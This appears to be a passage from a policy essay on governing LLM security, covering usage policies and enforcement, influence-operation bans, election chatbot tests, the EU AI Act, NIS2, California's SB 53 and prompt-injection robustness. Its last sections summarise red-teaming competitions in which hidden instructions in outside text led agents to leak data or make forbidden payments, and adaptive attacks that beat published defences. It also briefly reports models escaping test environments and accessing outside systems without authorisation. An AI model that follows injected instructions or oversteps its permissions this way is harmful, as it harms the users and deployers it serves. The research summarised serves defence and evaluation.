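Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* applied these duties only where a model's output reached consumers, and excluded dealings between businesses. The duties now cover anyone who uses Anthropic's models for a high-risk recommendation, so an employer that ranks job applicants internally has to comply.

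OpenAI's policy forbids anyone to build or offer a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". The 2025 wording banned providing such advice in general. Even then, Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* pointed out that the model continued to answer legal and medical questions. The law firm saw the rule as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for the answers.

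### What passes to the deployer

The online shop could sign up for a model in minutes without its managers ever reading the duties that come with it. Under Anthropic's terms, the shop must tell customers at the start of each chat, or in the interface, that they are dealing with AI. It must also make sure that its agent's actions comply with the policy, including those taken through tools and connected systems. If a line in the courier's report leads the agent to harass a customer, the shop can't escape responsibility just by blaming the model.

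A clinic or law firm takes on more of the burden because it has to find and pay the qualified reviewer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers and usage terms as a way for LLM companies to shift liability to users. A fair argument for this arrangement is that the clinic, unlike the provider, knows the patient. But a provider that trains a model to sound confident about medicine also contributes to the risk, and a small clinic can rarely negotiate the terms.

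Reviewers may also approve decisions with little scrutiny, since none of the three companies limits how many cases one person may review in an hour. Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful, and a clerk who approves hundreds of refusals a day would probably not meet that standard. The provider would struggle to detect this because the approvals happen in the deployer's own software.

### From a flagged request to a ban

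Providers enforce their policies in roughly this order.

1. Classifiers score requests and answers for signs of misuse. Some work in real time and block the answer. Anthropic warns that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke the rules.
2. The provider examines the account. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mixture of automated systems and human review. Reviewers can compare requests over time and look for other accounts with the same habits.
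3. The provider chooses a response. Anthropic may warn the user, slow or limit the account, suspend it or close it. Google notifies users of confirmed violations, and repeated ones may cost them their generative AI tools or restrict their whole Google account. OpenAI and Google both accept appeals.
4. The provider passes on what it has found. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. With scams, OpenAI and Meta have each shared information that helped further investigations.
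5. Investigators look for the same people again. OpenAI finds that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with some of their behaviour changed to avoid detection.

A ban therefore delays abusers more than it removes them. It may still be worth imposing, since a scam centre that has to open new accounts and rebuild its routines every month has less time to defraud people.

### What the 2026 threat reports found

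Providers publish some of their investigations. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned accounts linked to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Both campaigns used false fronts, and both used ChatGPT for only part of their work.

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. At least some false claims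 spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and write the pitches. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies.

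OpenAI concluded that stories placed in established media had reached more people than fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Editors would have blocked the more successful method by checking whether contributors existed, whatever model the operators used.

Earlier cases in 2026 follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's August ban on accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* partly corroborates this account, reporting that the institute's website listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI's February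 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign.

These reports show that providers catch real operations, but not how many they miss. A longer list of cases could mean more misuse or better detection. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can check only some of the details. For example, OpenAI did not name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles.

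The reports are also weak evidence of harm. Some claims of success came from progress reports that the operators wrote for their superiors, and they had good reason to exaggerate. Providers also can't see the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that attackers may use different models at different stages, so a banned group may do more of its work with other models.

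Better evidence would include the time from an account's first misuse to its ban and the share of bans that providers reverse on appeal. Independent testers could also open accounts, imitate known forms of misuse and count how many the provider catches. They would currently need permission, because OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing.

### A test of chatbots before the midterms

A test of voting information in autumn 2026 exposed a problem with safeguards, which may depend on how a person reaches the model. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI services. By late October, Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

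In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained outdated or inaccurate facts, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. Gardner reports that about a third of Claude's answers on voting were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services refused or failed to answer Spanish questions about voting 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

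Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to a model. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises both positions from McQue's article. It remains unclear how much using the API contributed to Claude's error rate.

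However, the safeguards differ between Claude.ai and the API. Anthropic said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. Deployers that use the API write their own instructions, so a county that builds a voting assistant on Claude can't assume it has received the improvement and has to test the assistant through the interface its residents will use. Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) reports that researchers who used developer interfaces in 2024 judged half of the answers inaccurate and warned that such interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots.

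NPR ran a smaller test of five public chatbots on races in New York. All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four of them gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative test voter. NPR used only a few invented voters, so the test shows that the refusals can fail but not how often.

These failures also show a limit of governing by conduct. Anthropic forbids users to spread false information about voting procedures, but the people asking about deadlines broke no rule. Banning accounts would not have prevented the false information, because the model produced it.

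### The separate case for open-weight models

The provider of a hosted model still controls it, even when access is broad. Supporters of open-weight models want people to be able to run a model without needing permission, for three main reasons.

Outside researchers can examine a downloaded model much more closely than a hosted one. They can study its parameters and repeat a test on exactly the same version years later. With a hosted model, they see only the answers, and the provider may change the model between two tests. Critics of a company's safety work may also need that company's permission for some tests. Anthropic, for example, forbids users to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. Even with a downloaded model, researchers cannot determine from the parameters alone what was in the training data.

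A local model also keeps data under the deployer's control. A hospital can run it on its own machines, with no outside connection, so patient records never pass through a provider's monitoring. Whoever runs the model then has to secure the machines, keep the logs and look for misuse themselves, which may suit a large teaching hospital better than a small medical practice.

Of the arguments for broad access, independence from a single supplier has the clearest recent example. When a US export order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency from Anthropic's Mythos in June, the agency had no copy of its own to use. A provider can also raise its prices, retire a model or change its rules. OpenAI gave customers a month's notice of the policy that took effect on 20 November. A downloaded model stays available in all these cases, though it may perform worse.

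### Detection comes after harm

Critics of the fourth view point out that a provider can punish misuse only after it happens. The fake Iranian journalists had been publishing articles for about fifteen months when OpenAI disclosed the bans, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the start.

Real-time blocking answers part of this objection, because it stops a request before it hurts anyone. The strength of the rest depends on whether the harm can be undone. An editor can withdraw a false article and a bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can reverse a death caused by an attack on a hospital. Supporters of broad access can therefore accept entry checks for the few most dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI already require.

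### Everyone's requests become evidence

A provider that restricts users based on their conduct has to monitor them, which usually means scanning the requests of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Verified access also involves monitoring, but it can limit the closest monitoring to people who applied for stronger capabilities.

Automated scanning reduces the number of conversations that employees read. OpenAI says it monitors with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but customers have to trust that description. They also can't have both complete privacy and good detection, because the pattern that exposes a scam network may appear only across weeks of stored requests. Customers who can't accept this, such as lawyers with confidential files, have a good reason to run a local model.

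### Providers judge their own enforcement

The company that writes the rules also decides who has broken them, hears the appeals and reports on how well the system works. It may lose a customer with each ban and some of its reputation with each failure it publishes. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The review is a reason not to rely on promises, although it concerned safety commitments in general and does not show that the companies ban fewer abusers.

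Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Testing a model is also different from auditing enforcement, which would require account records and a sample of decisions, including decisions not to act.

Supporters can reply that banks also monitor their own customers for fraud, and that the usual remedy is an outside inspector rather than a ban on opening accounts. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the inspector has legal powers. A provider can also give up its own rules when negotiating with a powerful customer, and the Pentagon has refused outright to accept Anthropic's limits on use.

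### Policies do not bind downloaded models

A usage policy works because the provider can see an account and close it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account to close. The developer can forbid the same uses in a licence, but it will probably never learn of a breach, and the user can retrain the model to refuse less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing and were also looking into DeepSeek, a Chinese model available for download.

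Supporters answer that fraud remains a crime whatever software the fraudster uses, and that most misuse depends on somebody else's service. A scammer needs a way to reach victims and receive their money, so social networks and banks can still act. These controls work less well against an attack that a criminal can prepare entirely in private. How much that matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones.

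## Fifth view: set binding rules in public law

A usage policy binds only the customers who accept it, and the company that wrote it can change it. Supporters of the fifth view want legislatures to set minimum security duties for those who build or deploy LLMs, and want someone outside the company to check whether those duties are met.

### Why contracts and promises may fall short

An LLM often harms people who did not choose it. An employer that uses one to score CVs picks the product and agrees the terms with the provider. An applicant whom the LLM wrongly rejects has no contract with the provider and may never find out that the employer used it.

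This affects how much firms spend on protection. Suppose a safeguard would cost the online shop £100,000 a year and prevent expected losses of £60,000 to the shop and £90,000 to its customers. The safeguard is worth more than it costs, but the shop would lose £40,000 a year by buying it. A rival that did without it could charge less, and few customers would notice the difference in security. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore made the general point in *The economics of information security* (2006) that systems are prone to fail when the people guarding them do not suffer from the failure. A legal duty helps because the rival has to pay for the safeguard too.

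Companies also have reason to invest in security, since breaches are expensive and embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI set up their identity checks for cyber work on their own initiative. But a company can withdraw voluntary measures, and the review that Here & Now reported found leading AI companies quietly withdrawing some safety protocols. California Governor Gavin Newsom compares leaving regulation to the companies to "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

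Law can also cover a company's use of its own models. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A usage policy for customers doesn't apply to a model that only the company's staff use. A legal duty to test open-weight models before release applies at the last point when the developer still controls them.

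### What the EU's AI Act demands, and from whom

The EU published its AI Act in July 2024. Its main security duties apply to companies that sell high-risk systems, organisations that deploy them, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

A system can count as high-risk if it is part of a product that safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring and credit. The list covers the recruitment system that scores CVs but almost certainly not the shop's refund agent, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the refund agent.

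The Act treats whoever sells a system under their own name as its provider, even when another company made the model inside it. A small firm that builds a CV-scoring product on another company's LLM is therefore responsible for the product's security, although it can't see how the model was trained. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, attacks on confidentiality and inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not mention prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a CV fits the last description well.

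Under Article 43, sellers of most of the listed systems assess their own compliance, so a binding duty doesn't always bring an outside check.

Deployers have separate duties under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. An employer that uses the CV system must:

- follow the seller's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
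- tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and tell applicants that it helps to decide about them;
- suspend the system and inform the seller and the authorities if using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines the term.

Under the EU AI Act, public authorities may not use a high-risk system that must be registered but is missing from the EU's register. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy association IAPP, advises deployers to show human oversight by documenting who reviews decisions, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system went wrong. Some deployers assume that an organisation chart is enough to prove this oversight.

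The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Testing must include adversarial testing, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so the Act does not always require outside testers.

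The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It plans to use the stronger powers when these are not enough.

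### The security chapter of the code of practice

The requirement for "adequate" cybersecurity is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains how a provider can show that it complies. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

A signatory first sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to withstand, such as criminal groups or its own employees, and its protections must match that goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes requirements for cybersecurity, physical security and insider risks, including checks on staff and outside security reviews. The main aim is to stop anyone from stealing the model's parameters or releasing them without permission.

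The chapter also covers what the model can do. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a provider that judges a risk unacceptable must reduce it before moving to the next stage. It could filter the training data or release the model in stages. A staged release could include the verified access that Anthropic and OpenAI already use. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least "state of the art" unless a simpler one conclusively rules out the risk.

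The chapter applies to model providers, not to the systems deployers build on their models. A signatory could protect its model's parameters perfectly, and a hospital could still give an agent built on that model access to every patient's file.

### Which dates now apply

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Articles 15 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

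| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement against general-purpose model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the list, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
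| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard gets a legal presumption that it complies. The two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and following the code of practice does not give a company the same presumption.

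Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly delayed the Act's duties and left its overregulation in place. Supporters of binding rules object to the delay itself, because it lets an employer use a CV-scoring LLM for another year without meeting the Act's duties on security or oversight. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to that use.

### Company boards and the NIS2 directive

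For many hospitals and utilities, an older EU law, the NIS2 directive of 2022, already matters more. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and public administration. Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of the body must take training, and national law must make it possible to hold the body liable for infringements.

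The measures include access control, incident handling and supply-chain security. After a significant incident, the organisation has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

NIS2 has no special rules for LLMs, but an agent that opens patient records is part of the hospital's information systems. The hospital's board cannot leave the agent's permissions entirely to the IT department and then plead ignorance. This supports the first view, since the law puts the LLM under the same programme as the hospital's other systems. However, NIS2 takes effect through national laws, several of which were passed late, and directors' legal exposure varies between countries. A board can also approve measures it barely understands,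 even after training.

### California's SB 53

California requires companies to disclose their safety practices but mostly lets them decide what those practices are. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly. He signed its successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

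SB 53 covers companies that train the largest "frontier" models. The security firm ObjectSecurity explains that those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have stricter duties. They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights. They must also send the state's emergency office their risk assessment results, normally every three months, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*. These assessments cover the companies' internal use of their models, so they partly address Toh's point about uses behind closed doors.

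Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* praises SB 53 for creating a continuous feedback loop between companies and regulators. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the law produces "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. The analysis scores the law against its own set of principles, so a disclosure law was always likely to score low. But the criticism is fair, because a company with a weak framework can comply by publishing and following it.

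Whistleblowers could help expose companies that ignore their own frameworks, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The main protection covers employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something alarming.

### What the first year showed

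The fullest assessment so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. It describes SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, serious harm may happen first. The law therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence and allows public bodies to check it.

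During the year, hypothetical risks became documented ones as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. However, Singer and colleagues still have to discuss which companies such laws should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

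So SB 53 has spread quickly, but the "verify" half is unfinished, and one year is too short to show whether disclosure prevented any harm. Carnegie's account is not wholly detached, because one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the state report that proposed this approach and now works at Anthropic.

On 18 November 2026, California's government published recommendations that go much further than SB 53. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI that designs its own successors. Governor Newsom partly justifies the recommendations by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier but now supports much of what it would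 have required. These are only recommendations so far, and the US Justice Department has a task force that targets California's AI laws.

### Who would do the outside checks

Two other new Californian laws prepare for outside audits without requiring any. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state approves independent organisations to assess AI systems. If someone later sues an audited company, the audit is relevant to liability but does not settle it. The criteria for approving auditors are due by May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

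Registration is useful because auditors have a reason to go easy on companies that choose and pay them. A state could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or rechecking a sample of their work. It would also have to guarantee auditors access to more than the published framework and the finished model, because they can't tell from the framework whether engineers follow it, and testing the model reveals little about how well the company guards its parameters. Auditing a deployer requires different evidence, such as the agent's permissions and logs.

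There may not be enough qualified outside evaluators. The EU's code calls for independent ones but makes an exception for providers that search and find none. The exception is sensible while the profession is small, but a regulator would need to check how hard the provider looked.

### Britain's voluntary code

The UK Government first chose a voluntary code and planned to turn it into an international standard. The *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* contains 13 principles for the whole life of an AI system. One provision allows an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, which amounts to least privilege. Another calls for organisations to check whether an outside provider follows the code.

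The government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write practical guidance. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes the code as the basis for a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI has since turned that specification into a full European standard, *EN 304 223*, which arranges the 13 principles in five phases and includes retirement, a stage that many frameworks leave out. The standard was available before the bodies working on the AI Act had finished any of their own standards.

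A company can ignore the code or the standard without breaking the law. It could still have to follow them if large customers write them into contracts or a government requires them of its suppliers. The hospital that buys an LLM product would then have specific requirements to ask its vendor to meet. But a voluntary standard protects a job applicant least when the employer doesn't ask its vendor to follow it.

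### Rules that arrive late in a model's life

More binding rules won't help much if they apply at the wrong point. In their study of 32 stages in an LLM's life cycle, Batzolis and colleagues linked 33 provisions from the American, EU and ISO frameworks to particular parts of that cycle. Eleven of the provisions cover data and model development, and ten of those govern decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 provisions for later stages instead require evidence, such as documents, logs or reports.

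The frameworks therefore cover the early decisions, but mostly do not require anyone to prove what was decided. When the data team hands its records to the team that trains the model, no outside body checks that they are complete. The deployer later becomes responsible for oversight and logging without seeing either team's choices. It could keep every log the law requires and still not discover that an attacker had poisoned the training data.

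The study counts provisions, but one strict rule can matter more than ten vague ones. Batzolis and colleagues also acknowledge that others might assign some provisions to different stages. Their claim that the early stages lack enforcement is too strong for the most capable models, since the AI Office can now demand information and require providers to reduce risks. It holds better for other models, where regulators have fewer powers over development. Batzolis and colleagues suggest extending the logic of compliance checks to the early stages. Before training ends, for example, an inspector could examine records of where the data came from, while replacing bad data is still fairly easy.

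### Can an LLM meet existing security duties?

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) argues that using LLMs to build or run security systems often conflicts with good practice and with legal duties. An LLM's output is a statistical prediction, so nobody can fully foresee it or trace its causes. Ludvigsen prefers symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, but thinks it too has trouble meeting traceability duties.

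Part of his case is out of date. He concludes from 2022 and 2023 studies of the coding assistant Copilot that LLMs are unfit to write anything but the simplest code. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, so lack of skill is no longer a good general reason to keep LLMs out of security work.

His point about unpredictability is stronger. Article 15 will require high-risk systems to "perform consistently", and an LLM may score the same CV differently on two occasions. But the duty applies to the whole system, and the article does not require every component to be predictable. A bank that lets an LLM draft a payment and has ordinary code check the account and the sum can show that the check always works. Ludvigsen himself proposes secondary systems around the LLM and recommends avoiding LLMs in some situations. His argument therefore supports the second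 view's limits on untrusted models more than it supports a general ban. His argument is hardest to answer where no simple check exists, as when an LLM judges whether an applicant seems suitable.

### Rules that date quickly

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The last high-risk rules will apply seven years after the proposal. Numerical thresholds in law can go out of date even sooner. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the code's security chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that this threshold may soon no longer match that group.

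Legislators can put a general duty in the statute and leave the details to documents that are easier to revise. The European Commission can change the computing threshold without a new Act. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the Legislature must adopt them. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change them directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Delegation is faster but gives officials more power, and the EU's missing standards show that technical bodies can also be slow.

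Some duties should last much longer than a threshold, such as the duty to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, whatever the size of its model.

### The burden on small firms

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more customers than a five-person firm can. Strict rules may therefore protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Legislators have partly dealt with this by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. The EU's 2026 amendment also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

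These exemptions help small developers more than they help a small clinic that uses a high-risk system. The clinic still needs a trained person to oversee it. But duties on large providers can save the clinic work. It has no bargaining power to demand an outside security review, and it probably could not judge the results of its own tests. Even British finance firms mostly rely on the supplier's assurances. A legal minimum would make those assurances more reliable, provided somebody checks them.

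### What counts as secure enough

The most serious objection is that there is no agreed test for whether an LLM is secure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal gaps in the provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that requirement does not mention cybersecurity. Companies trying to comply may not know how much security is enough, and others can argue that their weak protection was "appropriate".

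Supporters reply that the law often requires reasonable care without setting a numerical test. NIS2 already requires organisations to consider the state of the art, the cost and the likely damage. A regulator can also check many useful things today, including whether an agent can open records it doesn't need, whether a named person can stop it and whether the logs survive an incident. In the CV system, for example, a regulator can check whether the system's login can change other applicants' scores.

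This reply works well for deployers' permissions, but less well for the model's own resistance to attack. The six cyber agencies warned that reliably validating an agent's security may be nearly impossible, so passing a legal test could give false reassurance. For now, legislators have better grounds to require outside testing and publication of the results than to certify a model as safe. How much more they could reasonably demand depends on whether providers can train a model to ignore hostile instructions.

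## Can a model be made to ignore hostile instructions?

If a model reliably ignored hostile instructions, the online shop could let its refund agent open the whole customer database and pay out large sums, because an instruction hidden in a courier's report would have no effect. If no model can, the shop still needs the second view's limits outside the model. The best models now resist nearly all attacks in the standard tests, but attacks designed for one particular system still often succeed.

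Providers mainly train the model on examples of attacks and add filters that inspect its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes "probes" that check tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both, but either can miss an attack unlike those it was trained on.

### The 2025 competition

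In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public competition to see how often AI agents break their rules under attack. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the competition tested 22 leading models, whose names the organisers hid, in 44 simulated workplaces with tools and written rules. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to leak private data, take forbidden actions or break other rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants repeatedly got every model to cause every kind of harm they were asked to target.

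Instructions hidden in outside text succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the gap was wider, at 36.8% against 4.2%. An agent that reads other people's documents is therefore much more vulnerable to attack than its performance in chat suggests.

These percentages depend on what the organisers counted. The published overall success rate is 12.7% of user sessions, but the rate per attempt is about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts). A vendor could correctly quote either figure.

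The organisers also replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attempt made the model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look perfect because it has only been tested against weak attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which had mostly replayed known attacks or used weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and let it revise each attack after it failed, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

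One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to get past the defence. Two defences that give the model extra reminders of its real task had failure rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks and more than 95% against adaptive ones. The strongest of four filters still failed 71% of the time. Keeping a defence secret helped a little. One defence failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time against one who knew exactly how it worked.

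Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every scenario.

These results do not mean that a hostile email has a 90% chance of working, because the attacker could refine an attack over many tries and sometimes saw the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email would not see. Many of the defences were also research prototypes, tested one at a time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping careless attackers. They add that in image recognition, training has produced real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. A language model trained this way might resist attacks better than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

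### A second competition, with newer models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. All the attacks arrived in outside text, such as an email, a web page or a file. An attack generally counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

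That 0.5% is not comparable with the 27.1% from 2025, because the later contest counted attempts instead of sessions, used different scenarios and required concealment. Its results do allow a comparison among the 13 models, since they faced similar numbers of attackers under the same rules.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Even so, participants beat the most robust model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who finds a way past the most robust model can probably use it against many others.

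### The 2026 system cards

Providers report their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Gray Swan turns successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that gives providers a common measure. The table shows Anthropic's September results for three models, all tested on the same version of the benchmark. It gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries.

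| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 tries, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic chose what to publish. Fable 5.1's result also includes responses from the older Opus 4.8, because other safety filters passed the request to it in 23% of runs, but this made little difference to the success rate.

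In July, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 tries. The rate rose to 4.8% after the benchmark gained new scenarios and attacks, so the result depends heavily on the test, even for the same model and number of tries.

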